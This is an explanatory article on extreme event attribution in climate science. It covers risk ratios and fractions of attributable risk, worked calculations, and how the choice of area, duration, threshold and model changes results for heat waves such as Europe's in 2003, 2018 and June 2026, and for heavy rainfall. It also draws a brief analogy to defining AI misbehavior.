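# How the Definition of an Extreme Event Changes Attribution Results, in Climate Science and for AI Incidents

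## What event attribution measures, and why the event must be defined first

Extreme event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how much human-caused climate change altered the likelihood or severity of a particular heat wave, flood, drought or storm. Stott and colleagues published the first such study in 2004, on the European summer of 2003, and found that human-caused warming had made a summer that hot more than twice as likely. Research groups can now produce a result within days of an event. According to the US National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026), such studies can be useful for public understanding, planning and risk management, law and policy, and research.

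Each of these results depends on how researchers define the event before they calculate anything. A heat wave has no natural boundaries, so they must decide where it was, when it began and ended, whether to count the days or the nights, and how hot it must be. Changing any of these choices can change the result. Anyone who asks what made an AI system's misbehavior more likely must likewise first decide which actions count as misbehavior.

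### Two probabilities, compared

Researchers can usefully estimate how much climate change altered the odds of an extreme event. After a disaster, people tend to ask instead whether climate change caused it. The National Academies' earlier report, *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016), rejects that yes-or-no question as badly posed. Most extremes could have happened without climate change, since weather records are too short to show everything the older climate could produce. Human influence also now reaches the whole climate system, so it plays some part in every storm and every hot day.

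To do so they compare two situations. The factual world is the climate as it is, human emissions included. The counterfactual world is the same climate with those emissions removed. Let p1 be the probability of the event in the factual world, usually in any one year, and p0 its probability in the counterfactual world. Two measures express the difference, the risk ratio (RR) and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR):

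RR = p1 / p0

FAR = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − 1/RR

Suppose that heat of a certain severity has a 10% chance of occurring in any year today, and would have had a 2% chance without human-caused warming. Then p1 = 0.10 and p0 = 0.02, so RR = 0.10/0.02 = 5 and FAR = 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.80, or 80%. The return period (the average time between such events, equal to 1/p) has dropped from 50 years to 10. A century of today's climate would have about ten of these heat waves, compared with two in the counterfactual climate, so eight of the ten are extra. The 2016 National Academies report explains an FAR of 80% in this way, as meaning that four out of five such events would not have happened in the counterfactual world. The 80% applies to the ten heat waves as a group, and nobody can identify which eight are the extra ones.

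RR and FAR carry the same information, but FAR is easier to misread. As RR grows, FAR approaches 100%, so large differences in RR become hard to see. Risk ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 give FARs of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. FAR is also hard to interpret when the cause has made the event rarer, as warming has done with cold spells in some regions. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, RR would be 0.2, meaning the cause had made the event one-fifth as likely, while FAR would be −400%.

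The FARs of several causes need not add up to 100%. If an extreme event hardly ever occurs when either a warmer climate or an El Niño (the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) is missing, the FAR is close to 100% for each of them. An FAR of 80% for climate change therefore does not mean that all other causes account for the remaining 20%. It also does not mean 80% confidence, since an estimate of 80% can have an uncertainty range of 10% to 95%.

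### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody can observe the counterfactual world, so researchers always have to calculate p0. One method is to run a large set of climate model simulations with human emissions and a matching set without them, then count how often the event occurs in each. With the numbers above, a thousand simulated years of each kind would contain about 100 events with emissions and about 20 without them.

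The other method starts from weather records. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020) describe their group's version in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*. They take a long series of observations, ideally 150 years, and fit a statistical distribution whose position depends on the global mean temperature. For heat, they assume that warming shifts the whole distribution upwards without changing its shape. This assumption is important because it lets them use many moderately hot years to help estimate the probability of a very hot one. They then calculate the probability of the event at today's global temperature, which gives p1, and at that of the late nineteenth century, which approximates p0. The method cannot separate global warming from local influences on heat, such as irrigation or air pollution. The group uses both methods and combines the results.

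Specialists disagree about whether the data should include the event that prompted the study. Philip and colleagues have left it out because the event is the reason the analysis was done, and one very hot final point steepens the trend. Cattiaux and Ribes (2018), in *Defining Single Extreme Weather Events in a Climate Perspective*, always include it because leaving it out could mean ignoring available information.

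### Why analysts count a class of events

Neither method can supply the probability of a heat wave exactly as it happened. Temperature varies continuously, and for a continuous quantity X the probability of landing on any single value x0 is zero:

Pr{X = x0} = 0

A peak temperature recorded as 37.7°C has infinitely many further decimal places, and the probability that another day's peak would match all of them is zero in both the factual and counterfactual worlds. Since p1 and p0 would both be zero, the risk ratio would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

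Analysts therefore widen the event into a class of events. The usual class contains every outcome at least as extreme as the observed one, so that the probability they compute is Pr{X ≥ x0}, with x0 as the threshold. Cattiaux and Ribes prefer this class because it matches the way weather services compute return periods and because it suits most practical purposes. (Someone designing a hospital to cope with 38°C also needs to know about 39°C.)

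An analyst could instead count only outcomes in a narrow band around the observed value. Cattiaux and Ribes object that the resulting probability does not correspond to any return period, since it shrinks towards zero as the band narrows. They add that this approach can mislead about causes, because every contributing circumstance is necessary to produce the event exactly as it was, so a trivial influence looks as indispensable as a large one. The storyline approach, the main alternative, does not use such probabilities and traces how climate change altered the course of one specific event.

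When a study defines an event as a class, its answer no longer concerns the actual event alone. The 2016 National Academies report illustrates this with Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. A researcher who is asked whether climate change caused Sandy might instead ask how much human influence raised the odds of a tropical or post-tropical storm making landfall in northern New Jersey with winds above 65 knots. That class includes Sandy, but it would also include a storm with winds of 66 knots that did little damage.

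### The choices in an event definition

An event definition consists of five choices: the variable, the area, the period, the threshold and the conditions. The heat wave over western Europe in the second half of June 2026 illustrates all five, because several teams analyzed it and made different choices.

The choice of variable can greatly change the result. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026), from the group behind the protocol described above, treats daytime and nighttime temperatures separately. The group estimates that in the climate of 2003, such hot days in June would have been about 10 times less likely than they are now, and such hot nights more than 100 times less likely. The risk ratio is far larger for the nights even though they had warmed less, by about 1.3°C since 2003 compared with about 2°C for the days. This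 is possible because a risk ratio depends not only on the amount of warming but also on how much the variable normally fluctuates from year to year and how rare the threshold value is. The group also looked at wet bulb globe temperature, which combines heat with humidity and so better reflects the strain on a human body.

The area can be a continent or a county. World Weather Attribution drew a boundary around the worst-affected part of western Europe and also analysed 19 capital cities. Barnes, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves*, estimate that heat this extreme over the whole of England and Wales now occurs about once in twenty years. In some counties, though, the June heat had a return period of more than 200 years. The county figure is for that time of year, while the twenty-year figure includes the height of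 summer, so the two differ in season as well as area. Published estimates often differ in more than one choice at a time, which makes it hard to tell how much each choice contributed to the difference.

Choosing the period of an event means choosing its duration and its season. World Weather Attribution used the three hottest days and the three hottest nights, while *Anthropogenic climate change amplified the June 2026 Western European heatwave* (Zanchi, Holmberg and colleagues, 2026) used the week from 21 to 27 June. World Weather Attribution found that in the climate of 1976 these temperatures would have been virtually impossible in June, but only "highly unlikely" at any time of year. A class restricted to June excludes July and August, when the same heat is less unusual.

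Most analysts set the threshold at the value the event reached, but they can choose another. Lingwood, in the east of England, reached 37.7°C, which Zanchi and colleagues report as a new British record for June. The previous record was 35.6°C, set in 1976. June days above 35.6°C form a larger and milder class than June days of at least 37.7°C, with a different p1 and p0, though "record June heat" could fairly describe either class. In their 2004 study, Stott and colleagues set the threshold below what Europe experienced in 2003. Cattiaux and Ribes acknowledge that a lower threshold makes the probabilities easier to estimate, but point out that it understates how rare the event was.

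Conditioning means computing both probabilities only for cases that share some circumstance of the observed event, such as the sea temperature or the wind pattern. Limiting the class to June is a mild form of conditioning. Zanchi and colleagues went much further by selecting past occasions when the pattern of air pressure over Europe resembled that of the June week. The occasions from 1988 to 2025 were up to 2.5°C warmer than those from 1950 to 1987. Their main result is therefore a temperature difference for a given weather pattern, not a risk ratio.

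The choice of counterfactual is separate from the event definition but affects the numbers just as much. World Weather Attribution compared the June heat with the climates of 1976 and 2003, years that many Europeans remember for their heat. The factor of 10 for daytime heat therefore reflects only the warming since 2003. The same class of days would have a higher risk ratio if compared with a climate without human influence.

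### Right answers to different questions

Three estimates of how much more likely climate change made the heat of June 2026 can all be correct, because they measure different things. One estimate, 10 times more likely (a FAR of 90%), is for days in western Europe since 2003. Another, more than 100 times (a FAR above 99%), is for nights. The estimate from the climate models that Barnes and colleagues used, 3 to 7 times (a FAR of 67% to 86%), is for England and Wales in comparison with a world without human-caused warming. Estimates for the British heat of 2018 conflicted for a similar reason.

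The work of Barnes and colleagues contains a likely case of real disagreement between estimates. They conclude that maximum temperatures would have been around 3 to 4°C lower without human-caused warming, but their climate models alone give a difference of only 1.4 to 1.8°C. The team regards the lower estimate as conservative because the model runs cover changes up to the recent past and not up to 2026, which must account for some of the gap. Any remaining gap between estimates for the same class of event and the same counterfactual is error, which better data or better models could reduce. More data will not bring the factor of 10 for days and the factor of 100 for nights together, because they describe different classes of event.

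Two 2011 studies of the 2010 Russian heat wave seemed to conflict because one team studied the size of the event and the other its frequency. Dole and colleagues concluded that the heat wave was largely natural, since the temperatures went far beyond anything the long-term trend could explain. Rahmstorf and Coumou concluded that human influence was significant, because the trend, though small, had greatly increased the chance of passing a given temperature. The 2016 National Academies report reconciles the two conclusions with model estimates from Otto and colleagues. Heat of that magnitude had a return period of 99 years in the climate of the 1960s and 33 years in that of the 2000s, a risk ratio of 3. Over the same decades, heat waves of a given rarity became only slightly hotter, compared with how far July 2010 stood above an average July.

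Whether the European summer of 2003 would count as hot or cold in 2100 depends on the area and period chosen. Cattiaux and Ribes compared it with climate projections that assume high emissions. Averaged over the three summer months and a large part of Europe, the temperatures of 2003 would be ordinary by about 2040 and a cold extreme by 2100. But the daily temperatures recorded in Paris in early August 2003 would still be unusually hot for those dates in 2100, at around the 99th percentile.

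## Why larger areas and longer periods raise the risk ratio for heat

Temperature averaged over a continent and a season changes little from year to year, so a degree or two of warming carries it outside its former range. The temperature on a single day in one city varies much more with wind and cloud, and the same warming is small compared with that variation. The European summer of 2003 could therefore count as cold in 2100, while its hottest days in Paris would still count as hot.

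Researchers usually get a higher risk ratio when they define a heat wave over a larger area or a longer period, even though warming has added about the same number of degrees under either definition.

### A distribution shifted by warming

A short calculation shows why. It assumes that a temperature, such as the average of a region's hottest week each year, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). The standard deviation s measures how far a typical year is from the mean, so it represents internal variability. The calculation also assumes that warming has shifted the whole curve up by d degrees without changing its shape, as Philip and colleagues do when they analyze heat in weather records.

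Let m be today's mean and x0 the threshold. The threshold lies z1 standard deviations above the mean, where

z1 = (x0 − m) / s

Statisticians write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The probability of reaching the threshold today is the remaining share:

p1 = 1 − Φ(z1)

In the counterfactual world the mean is d degrees lower. The same threshold therefore stands (x0 − m + d)/s standard deviations above it, which equals z1 + d/s. So

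p0 = 1 − Φ(z1 + d/s)

RR = p1 / p0 = [1 − Φ(z1)] / [1 − Φ(z1 + d/s)]

For an event of a given rarity today, RR therefore depends only on the size of the warming relative to the variability. This ratio, d/s, is the signal-to-noise ratio, so halving the variability has the same effect on RR as doubling the warming.

Suppose that an event has a 1-in-10 chance of occurring this year, so that p1 = 0.10 and z1 = 1.28, and that warming has added 1°C. Three levels of variability give very different answers:

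| Standard deviation s | d/s | p0 | Return period without warming | RR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.5 | 3.7% | 27 years | 2.7 | 63% |
| 1°C | 1 | 1.1% | 89 years | 8.9 | 89% |
| 0.5°C | 2 | 0.05% | about 1,940 years | 194 | 99.5% |

In every row, the event is equally rare today and would have been 1°C cooler without warming. Someone who saw only the risk ratios might conclude that climate change had contributed far more to the last event than to the first. The first halving of s multiplies RR by about 3.3 and the second by about 22, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster with distance from the mean.

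### Why averaging reduces the noise but not the warming

Averaging lowers s because different places and different days do not all fluctuate together. If n places each have standard deviation s, and each pair of them has correlation ρ (0 if their temperatures are unrelated, 1 if they rise and fall in step), then the standard deviation of their average is

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If temperatures in four places each have a standard deviation of 2°C and are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 1°C, and the RR in the table rises from 2.7 to 8.9. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to about 1.6°C and the RR rises to 3.6. Neighboring districts usually lie under the same area of high pressure, so their temperatures correlate strongly, and adding more of them reduces the noise slowly. Averaging over time also reduces the noise. Consecutive days tend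 to have similar temperatures, but a hot week in June is a much weaker guide to the weather in late August, so a three-month average varies far less than a daily temperature.

Averaging over a larger area or a longer period hardly reduces the warming. Cattiaux and Ribes point out that, to a first approximation, climate change shifts daily temperatures in one place as much as it shifts seasonal temperatures over a region. Because the shift d stays roughly constant while the variability s falls, d/s rises, and RR rises with it.

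The table holds the event's rarity constant, but in practice changing the period also changes how unusual the event was, because a longer period can include ordinary weather. A longer period therefore raises the risk ratio only if the weather stayed unusual for long enough. Suppose that lengthening the period lowers s from 1°C to 0.7°C but turns a 1-in-10-year event into a 1-in-2-year event. With 1°C of warming, the risk ratio then falls from 8.9 to 6.5.

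### Tests in climate models

Climate models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can apply many event definitions to the same simulated weather and recalculate the risk ratio each time. Angélil, Stone and colleagues (2014) did this with two global models in *Attribution of extreme weather to anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions*. They simulated the three years from November 2008 with each model, 56 times under a factual scenario and 56 times under a counterfactual one. The factual runs used the greenhouse gas levels and sea temperatures of those years, while the counterfactual runs used preindustrial greenhouse gas levels and correspondingly cooler seas. Runs of the same model within a scenario differed only in their starting state, so the differences between them are internal variability.

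The team divided the world's land into 58 regions of about 2 million square kilometers each, roughly the size of a large weather system. They calculated risk ratios for hot and cold extremes lasting a day, five days and a month, both for each region's average temperature and for the individual grid cells inside it (the smallest units of area in a model, here some 150 to 200 kilometers across). For heat, they set the threshold at the level that the counterfactual climate exceeds about once a year, because a threshold chosen from the warmer factual runs would have left hardly any counterfactual cases to count.

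For one-day hot and cold extremes, the correlation between grid-cell and regional risk ratios was 0.95, and the regional values were only slightly further from 1. Duration had a larger effect than area. In both models, the risk ratios moved further from 1 as the event lengthened from a day to a month. When the researchers took the hot thresholds from the factual runs, the correlation fell to between 0.70 and 0.84 in one model and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the other. They thought this was mainly because such heat was rare in the counterfactual runs.

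Angélil, Stone and colleagues (2017) used seven sizes of area in *On the nonlinearity of spatial scales in extreme weather attribution statements*, because their earlier two sizes could not show what happens in between. They started with the same 58 regions, halved them five times, down to about 68,000 square kilometers, and then added the single grid cell. They used four climate models, with 15 to 100 runs per scenario, and kept the three durations. This time they studied hotter extremes, using a threshold that the counterfactual climate exceeds on one day in ten years.

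Average risk ratios for heat ranged from about 5 to 30 outside the tropics and from about 12 to 250 within them, depending on area, duration and model. Tropical temperatures fluctuate less, so the same warming stands out more there. An event's latitude therefore affects its risk ratio in the same way as its size does, by changing s.

When the team plotted the risk ratio against the area with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means that

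RR = c × A^k

where A is the area and c and k are constants. Each doubling of the area multiplies the risk ratio by the same factor. Drawing a straight line on ordinary axes between the largest and smallest areas can put the risk ratio for an intermediate size wrong by about 20%.

The relation lets analysts convert a published result to a slightly different area. Angélil and colleagues give the example of a five-day heat wave with an RR of 10 over an area of about 1.1 million square kilometers. For half that area, one model's conversion formula is

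RR(half the area) = 0.95 × RR + 0.01

which gives 9.51. The other three models give 9.07, 9.18 and 9.59. If every halving had the same effect, as the straight line implies, then cutting an area to one thirty-second of its size would reduce an RR of 10 to somewhere between 6 and 8. That is a modest change for such a large difference in area. Moderate disagreement about where to draw the boundary of a heat wave should therefore not alter the result much, as long as everyone is discussing the same few days.

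The choice of climate model often mattered more than doubling or halving the area. In the tropics, two of the models gave risk ratios for heat about five times as high as a third model did. Variability there was nearly the same in all of them and could not explain the gap, but the third model had warmed tropical land less, so its d was smaller. The team had also found in earlier work that three of the models produced too few very extreme temperatures in many regions. This mostly makes the human influence look too strong, although the error for heat went the other way over North America and parts of Asia.

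### The summer of 2018: "2 to 5 times" and "30 times"

Results can differ even more when definitions differ in duration, as two figures for the European heat of 2018 show. World Weather Attribution's *Heatwave in northern Europe, summer 2018* (2018), written in July while the heat was still building, used the hottest three-day average of daily maximum temperature at seven weather stations, from Dublin to northern Finland. Its best estimates of RR were 2.0 for Dublin, 3.3 for De Bilt in the Netherlands, 5.0 for Copenhagen, 3.0 for Oslo and 6 for Linköping in Sweden. These estimates were rough (the range for Oslo ran from 1 to 10), and news reports summarized them as an increase of at least 2 to 5 times. In December the UK's national weather service, the Met Office, announced that climate change had made that summer's temperatures in the UK 30 times more likely, based on the average over the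 whole country for June, July and August.

World Weather Attribution knew that its choices would produce lower risk ratios. It acknowledged that longer periods would show a stronger connection to global warming, but they would also have left it with less data. It used individual stations instead of an area average because people experience heat in the towns and villages where they live. For the previous year's heat wave in southern Europe, it had found that the risk ratio for the area average was at least twice that for individual stations.

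Nicholas Leach and colleagues set out to reconcile the two figures in a chapter of *Explaining Extreme Events of 2018 from a Climate Perspective* (Herring, Christidis and colleagues, 2020). They used factual and counterfactual simulations of 2018 from a single Met Office model, HadGEM3-A, and changed only the definition of the event. For each year they found the hottest day, the hottest 10 days and the hottest 90 days, and averaged temperatures over a single grid box, a region or all of Europe.

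For the British Isles, the risk ratio was 3.6 for the hottest day (90% range 2.9 to 4.8) and 43 for the hottest 90 days (27 to 84). The difference in average temperature between the factual and counterfactual worlds was the same at each duration, but the spread around those averages shrank as the duration grew, as the shifted-distribution model requires.

The 90-day event was also rarer. In the climate of 2018, heat like that of the whole season recurred about every 10.6 years, compared with 3.6 years for heat like that of the hottest day. Leach and colleagues judged this less important than the change in variability. A normal distribution gives a rough check, although they fitted other distributions. Their one-day figures imply a d/s of about 0.8 and their 90-day figures about 1.5, so s must have fallen by nearly half. The lower variability alone would have raised the RR from 3.6 to about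 16, whereas the longer return period alone would have raised it only to about 6.

The figure of 43 is probably too high. Summer temperatures over the British Isles vary less in HadGEM3-A than in reality, which inflates the risk ratio, especially for 90 days, as Leach and colleagues acknowledge. They take the event's return period from observations and then find the model temperature that is equally rare. This gives the right p1 but doesn't correct p0, which also depends on d/s, and d/s is too large when s is too small. In the worked example with s = 1°C, a model that understated s by 20% would give an RR of about 18 when the true value was 8.9.

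World Weather Attribution had found the same fault in the same model. For the three-day heat at Dublin, HadGEM3-A gave an RR of 40, while the station record and the other three sets of simulations gave about 2. The group discarded the HadGEM3-A result. A model with too little variability can therefore give as large a risk ratio for three days at one station as Leach and colleagues got by averaging over a season and a whole region. Researchers need to compare the model's variability with the observed record before they credit a high risk ratio to a broad definition.

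Longer periods did not raise the risk ratio everywhere in Europe. For Scandinavia, the best estimate was infinite for one day, 185 for 10 days and between 10 and 100 for 90 days. For Spain and Portugal, it fell from 2,000 to 110 and then to between 10 and 100. A normal distribution cannot produce an infinite ratio, because its upper tail has no limit. The distributions that Leach and colleagues fitted to the hottest days can have an upper limit. Without the effect of warming, that limit can lie below the threshold, which makes the event impossible in the counterfactual world, so p0 is zero and RR is infinite. Scandinavia's hottest day was extreme enough to give an infinite ratio, with an estimated return period of 150 years even in today's climate. The uncertainty range of that estimate is 26 to 26,000 years, though, so the infinite ratio shows little more than that such heat was very unlikely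 without warming.

Area had a clearer effect. With the duration fixed at 90 days, each region had an RR between 10 and 100, and the average over Europe had an RR of 1,000 (500 to 2,000).

A broader definition can also make it possible to estimate the risk ratio at all. In 2018 World Weather Attribution concluded that climate change had raised the odds of the Scandinavian heat but declined to say by how much, because summer weather at individual northern stations is so variable. For the July 2025 heat in Norway, Sweden and Finland, the group looked at a two-week period and found that climate change had made it about 2°C hotter and at least 10 times more likely (Euronews, 2025). Some of the contrast with 2018 must come from the 2025 event itself, since such a hot fortnight is now expected only about once every 50 years.

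### Europe's record year of 2014

The highest risk ratios come from averaging over both a long period and a large area. In 2014 Europe had its warmest year on record at the time. Uhe, Otto and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of methods*, estimated the human contribution with four methods, some using climate models and one using only observations. All four gave a risk ratio of at least 500 for the average temperature of the continent over the year.

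Those methods could set only a minimum for the RR, not a precise value, because the event was so rare in the counterfactual climate. *Attributing European Record temperatures of 2014*, a summary from the project that ran some of the simulations, reports that no model run without human influence produced a year as warm as 2014. The analysis of observations put the return period at about 30 years in today's climate and at least 4,000 years in a natural one. These rounded figures imply an RR of at least about 130. A few centuries of weather records cannot show whether an event happens every 4,000 years or every 15,000, and that uncertainty alone changes the RR by a factor of nearly four.

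The regional RR was below 10 in parts of Scandinavia, between 10 and 100 over much of Europe, and above 1,000 in Spain and France. Scandinavia's ratio was probably low because temperatures in the far north vary so much from year to year. An unremarkable year cannot explain it, since 2014 was especially warm there. The high values in Spain and France also show that a fairly small region can have a very large risk ratio if its temperatures vary little enough from year to year.

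The figure of 500 therefore applies only to the continent as a whole. A reader in Sweden who applied it to their own country would badly misjudge how much the odds of a year as warm as 2014 had changed there. According to the project's summary, the exact choice of region can change the result by a factor of ten when the event is an average temperature.

### What was exceptional about 2003

When the event is a whole year over a whole continent, the high ratio at least applies to what people were asking about. The 2003 heat wave is a harder case because analysts have used that name for events of very different sizes. In their 2004 study, Stott and colleagues averaged the temperature for June, July and August over southern Europe and the entire Mediterranean basin. About a third of that area was in North Africa, as Angélil and colleagues note, but most of the deaths occurred in western Europe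 during two weeks of August.

Cattiaux and Ribes recalculated the FAR of the 2003 heat for windows from a single day at a Paris weather station to three months over most of Europe. They used observed temperatures from 1950 to 2015 and estimated from climate models how much each place had warmed (about 1.5°C in Paris over that time). For p1 they adjusted every year's temperature to the climate of 2003, and for p0 to that of 1950. They assumed that only the mean had changed, so the simplest version of their calculation applies the shifted normal distribution to real data.

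The FAR rose with both area and duration. Comparing 2003 with the same dates in other years gave values from 75% to 100%, and less restrictive ways of treating the season gave values from 30% to 90%. The second range corresponds to risk ratios from about 1.4 to 10 for the same 2003 heat wave, relative to the climate of 1950.

The 2003 heat was most exceptional in smaller windows than those with the highest FAR. In Paris, the eight days from 5 to 12 August had a probability of about 4 in a million compared with the same dates in other years. The whole summer had a probability of about 5 in 10,000, more than a hundred times higher. When Cattiaux and Ribes also varied the area, they found that 2003 was less extreme over the full season and domain than over smaller windows.

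Cattiaux and Ribes accept that each of these FARs is valid for its own class of events, but they object to calling all of them the FAR of the 2003 heat wave. As a deliberately absurd example, they note that an analyst could calculate a FAR for the average global temperature over all of 2003. The result would be very high and correct, but almost useless for understanding the August heat in France. A perfect climate model would remove the error in HadGEM3-A but not this mistake, because the calculation itself is correct. The mistake is applying the result to a smaller event than the one it describes, which inflates the FAR for that event.

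### Definitions compared with datasets

In *The added value of yet another attribution study* (2026), Otto, Barnes and colleagues report that differences between datasets often explain more of the variation in results than the precise definition of the event does, particularly for temperature. They draw on a decade of studies by World Weather Attribution, and repeat the point in a keynote abstract, *Uncertain Numbers, Clear Causes* (2026).

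This fits what Angélil and colleagues found when they halved their areas and changed their models, as well as the station results from 2018. For three-day heat at Sodankylä in northern Finland, different sets of simulations gave risk ratios from 2.7 to more than 1,000 under a single definition. But for the British Isles, one model gave risk ratios of 3.6 and 43 under two definitions, so whether the definition or the model matters more depends on how much the definitions differ. If two teams study a few days of heat over a similar region and their risk ratios differ tenfold, their data or models are the first things to check. If one team averaged over a season, the definition may account for most of the difference.

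### Further warming

In *Importance of Framing for Extreme Event Attribution*, Kirchmeier-Young, Wan and colleagues (2019) examined how these effects change as the planet warms. They used large sets of climate simulations and a perfect-model approach, which treats a model's own output as if it were the real world so that errors in the model cannot distort the comparison between scales. Like the earlier teams, they found stronger attribution for longer periods and larger areas. They also found that the choice of scale matters less for temperature extremes as warming continues, because most regions see large changes in likelihood at every scale.

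The shifted distribution gives the same result if the threshold stays fixed while the climate warms. For heat that had a 1% chance of occurring each year before warming, the RR after 1°C of warming is about 3.4 if s = 2°C and about 37 if s = 0.5°C, an elevenfold difference. After 4°C, the figures are about 37 and 100, a less than threefold difference. The RR for the narrower distribution has reached its maximum because the event now happens every year, while the RR for the wider one is still rising.

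The risk ratio has no such ceiling when researchers study heat that is still rare at the time it occurs, because p0 for that heat keeps shrinking as the climate warms. According to beSpacific's summary of *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025), which covers 213 heat waves reported between 2000 and 2023, climate change made the median heat wave of 2000–2009 about 20 times more likely and the median heat wave of the following decade about 200 times more likely.

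As warming increases from 1°C to 4°C, the gap between narrow and broad definitions widens when measured by RR but shrinks when measured by FAR. For a 1-in-10 event, 2°C of warming gives an RR of 8.9 under a narrow definition (s = 2°C) and more than a million under a broad one (s = 0.5°C). The FARs for the same two definitions are 63% and 99.5% at 1°C of warming, and 99.5% and practically 100% at 4°C. At 4°C, either definition leads to the conclusion that the heat would almost never have occurred without warming.

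## Why rainfall responds differently to area and duration

Warming raises a summer's average temperature by about as much as a single day's, so the risk ratio for heat depends mainly on how much averaging reduces the variability. For rainfall, however, Cattiaux and Ribes point out that climate change alters the average only slightly, and differently from place to place, while it is expected to increase the heaviest falls more consistently. Lengthening the period or widening the area of a rainfall event therefore changes both the effect of warming and the variability, so the risk ratio can rise or fall.

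### Why short downpours should intensify most

Air can hold about 7% more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, a rate given by the Clausius–Clapeyron relation. A short, intense storm gets its rain from moisture already in the surrounding air, so its peak rainfall should increase at a similar rate. A season's total depends more on how often storms occur, which extra moisture does not determine.

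*AR6 WGI Chapter 11*, from the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC), reports that in climate models the added moisture increases extreme rainfall everywhere, by 4% to 8% per degree of warming. Changes in winds and storm tracks can strengthen or weaken that increase in a particular region. For example, they reduce extreme rainfall in large parts of the subtropics and add to it over the equatorial Pacific. Climate models differ much more on these circulation changes than on the moisture.

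Some short storms intensify even faster than 7% per degree. *Super-Clausius–Clapeyron scaling of extreme precipitation* (Da Silva and Haerter, 2025) analyzed rainfall recorded every 10 minutes at 514 German weather stations, using lightning strikes to separate thunderstorm rain from the steadier rain of large weather fronts. Extremes of each type increased by roughly 7% per degree of dew point (a measure of moisture in the air). But thunderstorm extremes were about eight times as intense as those of steadier rain, and thunderstorms supplied a larger share of the rain in moister air, so extremes of all rain combined increased at nearly twice that rate. For whole storms, the increase exceeded 7% per degree only for those lasting 15 to 60 minutes. This evidence is indirect because it compares moister and drier conditions within today's climate.

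Short, local rain also varies a great deal from year to year. Kendon, Fischer and Short (2023), in *Variability conceals emerging trend in 100yr projections of UK local hourly rainfall extremes*, ran 12 simulations of British weather from 1981 to 2080, assuming high emissions. Extreme hourly rainfall became 5% to 15% more intense per degree of regional warming. But a single simulation could produce a year of record downpours and then go several decades without a new local record.

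### A formula for rain

The calculation for heat shifted a bell curve upwards by d degrees. For rain, analysts commonly assume that warming multiplies all the heavy amounts by the same factor, 1 + g, where g is the proportional increase. Extreme rainfall also tends to have a fatter upper tail than a bell curve. Far out in such a tail, the probability of reaching an amount x is roughly proportional to a power of x:

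Pr{X ≥ x} ∝ x^(−a)

Without warming, a storm could reach the threshold x0 only if it would produce x0 × (1 + g) today. Putting both amounts into the expression above gives

RR = p1 / p0 = (1 + g)^a

The signal is g, and the exponent a reflects the noise. When rainfall varies little, a is high because slightly heavier rain is much rarer. With a = 10, a 7% increase in rainfall nearly doubles the probability of reaching the threshold.

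Suppose g is 4% for the wettest day of the year but 1% for the wettest three months. With a = 10, the risk ratio is 1.5 for the day and 1.1 for the three months. The two risk ratios would match only if averaging over the longer period raised a to about 39. Whether a longer definition strengthens or weakens the result therefore depends on which changes by the larger factor, g or a.

### Grid cells and whole regions

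In climate models, a region's risk ratio predicts the risk ratios of smaller places inside it less well for rain than for heat. Angélil and colleagues (2014) found that the correlation between grid-cell and regional risk ratios was 0.95 for hot days, 0.78 for days so wet that they occur about once a year, and 0.53 for days so wet that they occur about once in ten years. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relation accounts for, which is about 90% for heat, 61% for the yearly wet days and 28% for the ten-yearly ones.

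The team's explanation is that heat depends on processes that act over wide areas, such as the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation, whereas heavy rain depends on much smaller systems of rising air. Most of the drop from 0.78 to 0.53, however, probably comes from having too few cases. The factual runs covered 168 simulated years, so a one-in-ten-year wet day occurred only about 17 times, and in some regions it never occurred in the counterfactual runs. With so few cases, chance alone can change a ratio considerably. The correlations for heat also fell when counterfactual cases were scarce. The correlation of 0.78 is therefore the safer guide to how much area matters.

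The risk ratios for yearly wet extremes, averaged over the world's land, still rose as the duration increased from a day to a month. The researchers' explanation was that longer averages vary less. In the formula, *a* must have risen enough to outweigh any fall in *g*.

### How moving a boundary can reverse the result

A global average hides large differences between neighboring places. Angélil and colleagues (2017) used one model to study the northwestern United States, looking at months so wet that they occur about once a year. The risk ratio ranged from about 0.4 to 2.5 among individual grid cells, meaning that human influence had made such a month less than half as likely in some cells and more than twice as likely in others. When they averaged the ratios across the region for each of seven area sizes, the averages were between about 0.9 and 1.3.

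Heat rarely produces such reversals, because warming raises temperatures almost everywhere. For rain, moisture increases nearly everywhere, but changes in circulation increase rainfall in some places and reduce it in others. Imagine two neighboring districts where the air carries 7% more moisture. In one, weaker storms cut rainfall by 10%, leaving it about 4% lower overall. In the other, stronger storms add 3%, leaving it about 10% higher. With a = 10, the formula gives risk ratios of about 0.7 and 2.6. An analyst who drew the boundary around the first district would report that climate change had made the rain less likely, and one who drew it around the second would report that climate change had made it more likely. A boundary around both could give a ratio close to 1, which would describe neither district well.

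The range from 0.4 to 2.5 does not show that real places in the northwestern United States differ this much. Angélil and colleagues had found in earlier work that the contrasts between neighboring cells came from the way the model simulated the weather and could not be explained by sampling error. Global models represent air movements poorly at the scale of a single cell, so the ratio for one cell is unlikely to be reliable. More runs would reduce the sampling error without correcting this fault. *Dependence of the precipitation intensity distribution on spatial and temporal resolution* (2026) explains that measured rainfall intensity also depends systematically on resolution in space and time. The average over a cell more than a hundred kilometers wide is therefore a poor substitute for the rainfall in one town.

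Even much finer models can give different estimates of how much more frequent heavy rain will become. Kendon and colleagues compared a model with a 2.2-kilometer grid, which simulates large storm clouds directly, with a 12-kilometer model that uses a simplified formula for them. Hourly falls of more than 20 millimeters became four times as frequent between the 1980s and the 2070s in the finer model and 2.6 times as frequent in the coarser one. The finer model's estimate deserves more weight because it matched observations of recent hourly extremes better over most of Britain.

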